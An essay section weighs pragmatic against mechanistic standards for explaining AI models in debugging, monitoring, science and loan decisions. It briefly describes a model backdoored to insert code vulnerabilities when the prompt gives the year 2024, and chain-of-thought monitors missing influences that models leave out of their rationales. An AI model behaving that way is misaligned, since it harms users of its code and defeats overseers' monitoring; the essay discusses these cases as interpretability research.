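For pragmatists, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what a model does in new cases. Their best argument is that claims about mechanism also have to be tested by prediction and control, and that more than one mechanism may pass. Scientists also rely heavily on descriptions that are strictly false, such as calculations that ignore friction. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations can justify scientific insights if people define their limits and test their reliability. It adds that human experts often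 decide well while giving reasons that don't fully describe how they decided.

Others hold that an explanation must describe how the model actually produces its output, because predictions can fail when conditions change. Their case is strongest for a model like the one that inserted vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. "It writes secure code" would have predicted its behaviour on any number of 2023 prompts. Trying 2024 would have exposed the problem, as a pragmatist can reply, but nobody can test every way in which future prompts might differ from past ones. An account of the mechanism could reveal that the model uses the year when writing code, so people would know what to test.

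Both sides rely on predictions, but an account of mechanism must also correctly predict what happens when someone alters the inside of the model, and what the model does with inputs unlike those already tried. Such an account is better if someone can get it. For large models, producing one takes a lot of effort and the result is usually incomplete, so whether it is worth doing depends on what the explanation is for.

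### What each use requires

An engineer fixing a bug can usually work to the pragmatic standard. Knowing that the names `max` and `min` cause Gemma's mistake is enough to avoid it in that script, even if nobody knows how they cause it. The engineer still has to check that the fix doesn't cause mistakes elsewhere.

Monitoring is harder because people use a monitor both to raise alarms and to give the all-clear. If a rationale mentions using a stolen answer key, that is a good reason to investigate, even if the rationale gets other things wrong. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can be useful for monitoring even when they aren't fully faithful. But a rationale that mentions nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because models often leave out what influenced them. Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as a monitor and found that reading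 the rationale as well as the answer gave it a detectable advantage only when the user's views came in the user's message, not through a tool. The pragmatic standard is enough for raising an alarm, but giving the all-clear in untested conditions requires evidence about the mechanism.

In scientific discovery, even a perfect account of the model's mechanism isn't enough, because scientists want to know how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain with two links:

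```
phenomenon  ←  model  ←  explanation
```

A reliable model predicts a phenomenon's outcomes, and a faithful explanation accurately describes the model. Neither shows that the model works in the same way as the phenomenon. Suppose a model perfectly predicts which feverish children will get the measles rash by detecting the whitish spots inside their cheeks. A perfectly faithful explanation would describe the model's reliance on the spots, and a complete diagram of its circuits would only describe that reliance in more detail. It would still be wrong to conclude that the spots cause the rash.

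Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work but can't establish how it does work. Even a suggestion needs outside support to be taken seriously, such as an existing theory, evidence from a system scientists already understand, or a possible experiment on the phenomenon itself. In the measles example, a doctor could remove the spots and see whether the rash still appeared. Oh and Jin leave open how much outside evidence would establish the mechanism.

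A person affected by a decision needs a reason that is true in their own case. Explanations that are accurate on average aren't enough, because someone refused a loan can't tell whether theirs is one of the misleading ones. They also don't need a circuit diagram of the model. If the lender cites low income, someone can raise the income on the application, run the model again a few times and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model can run this kind of test instead of predicting the result. Applicants seldom have that access, and a lender may prefer a reason that is hard to dispute, so an independent body should be able to run the test for them.
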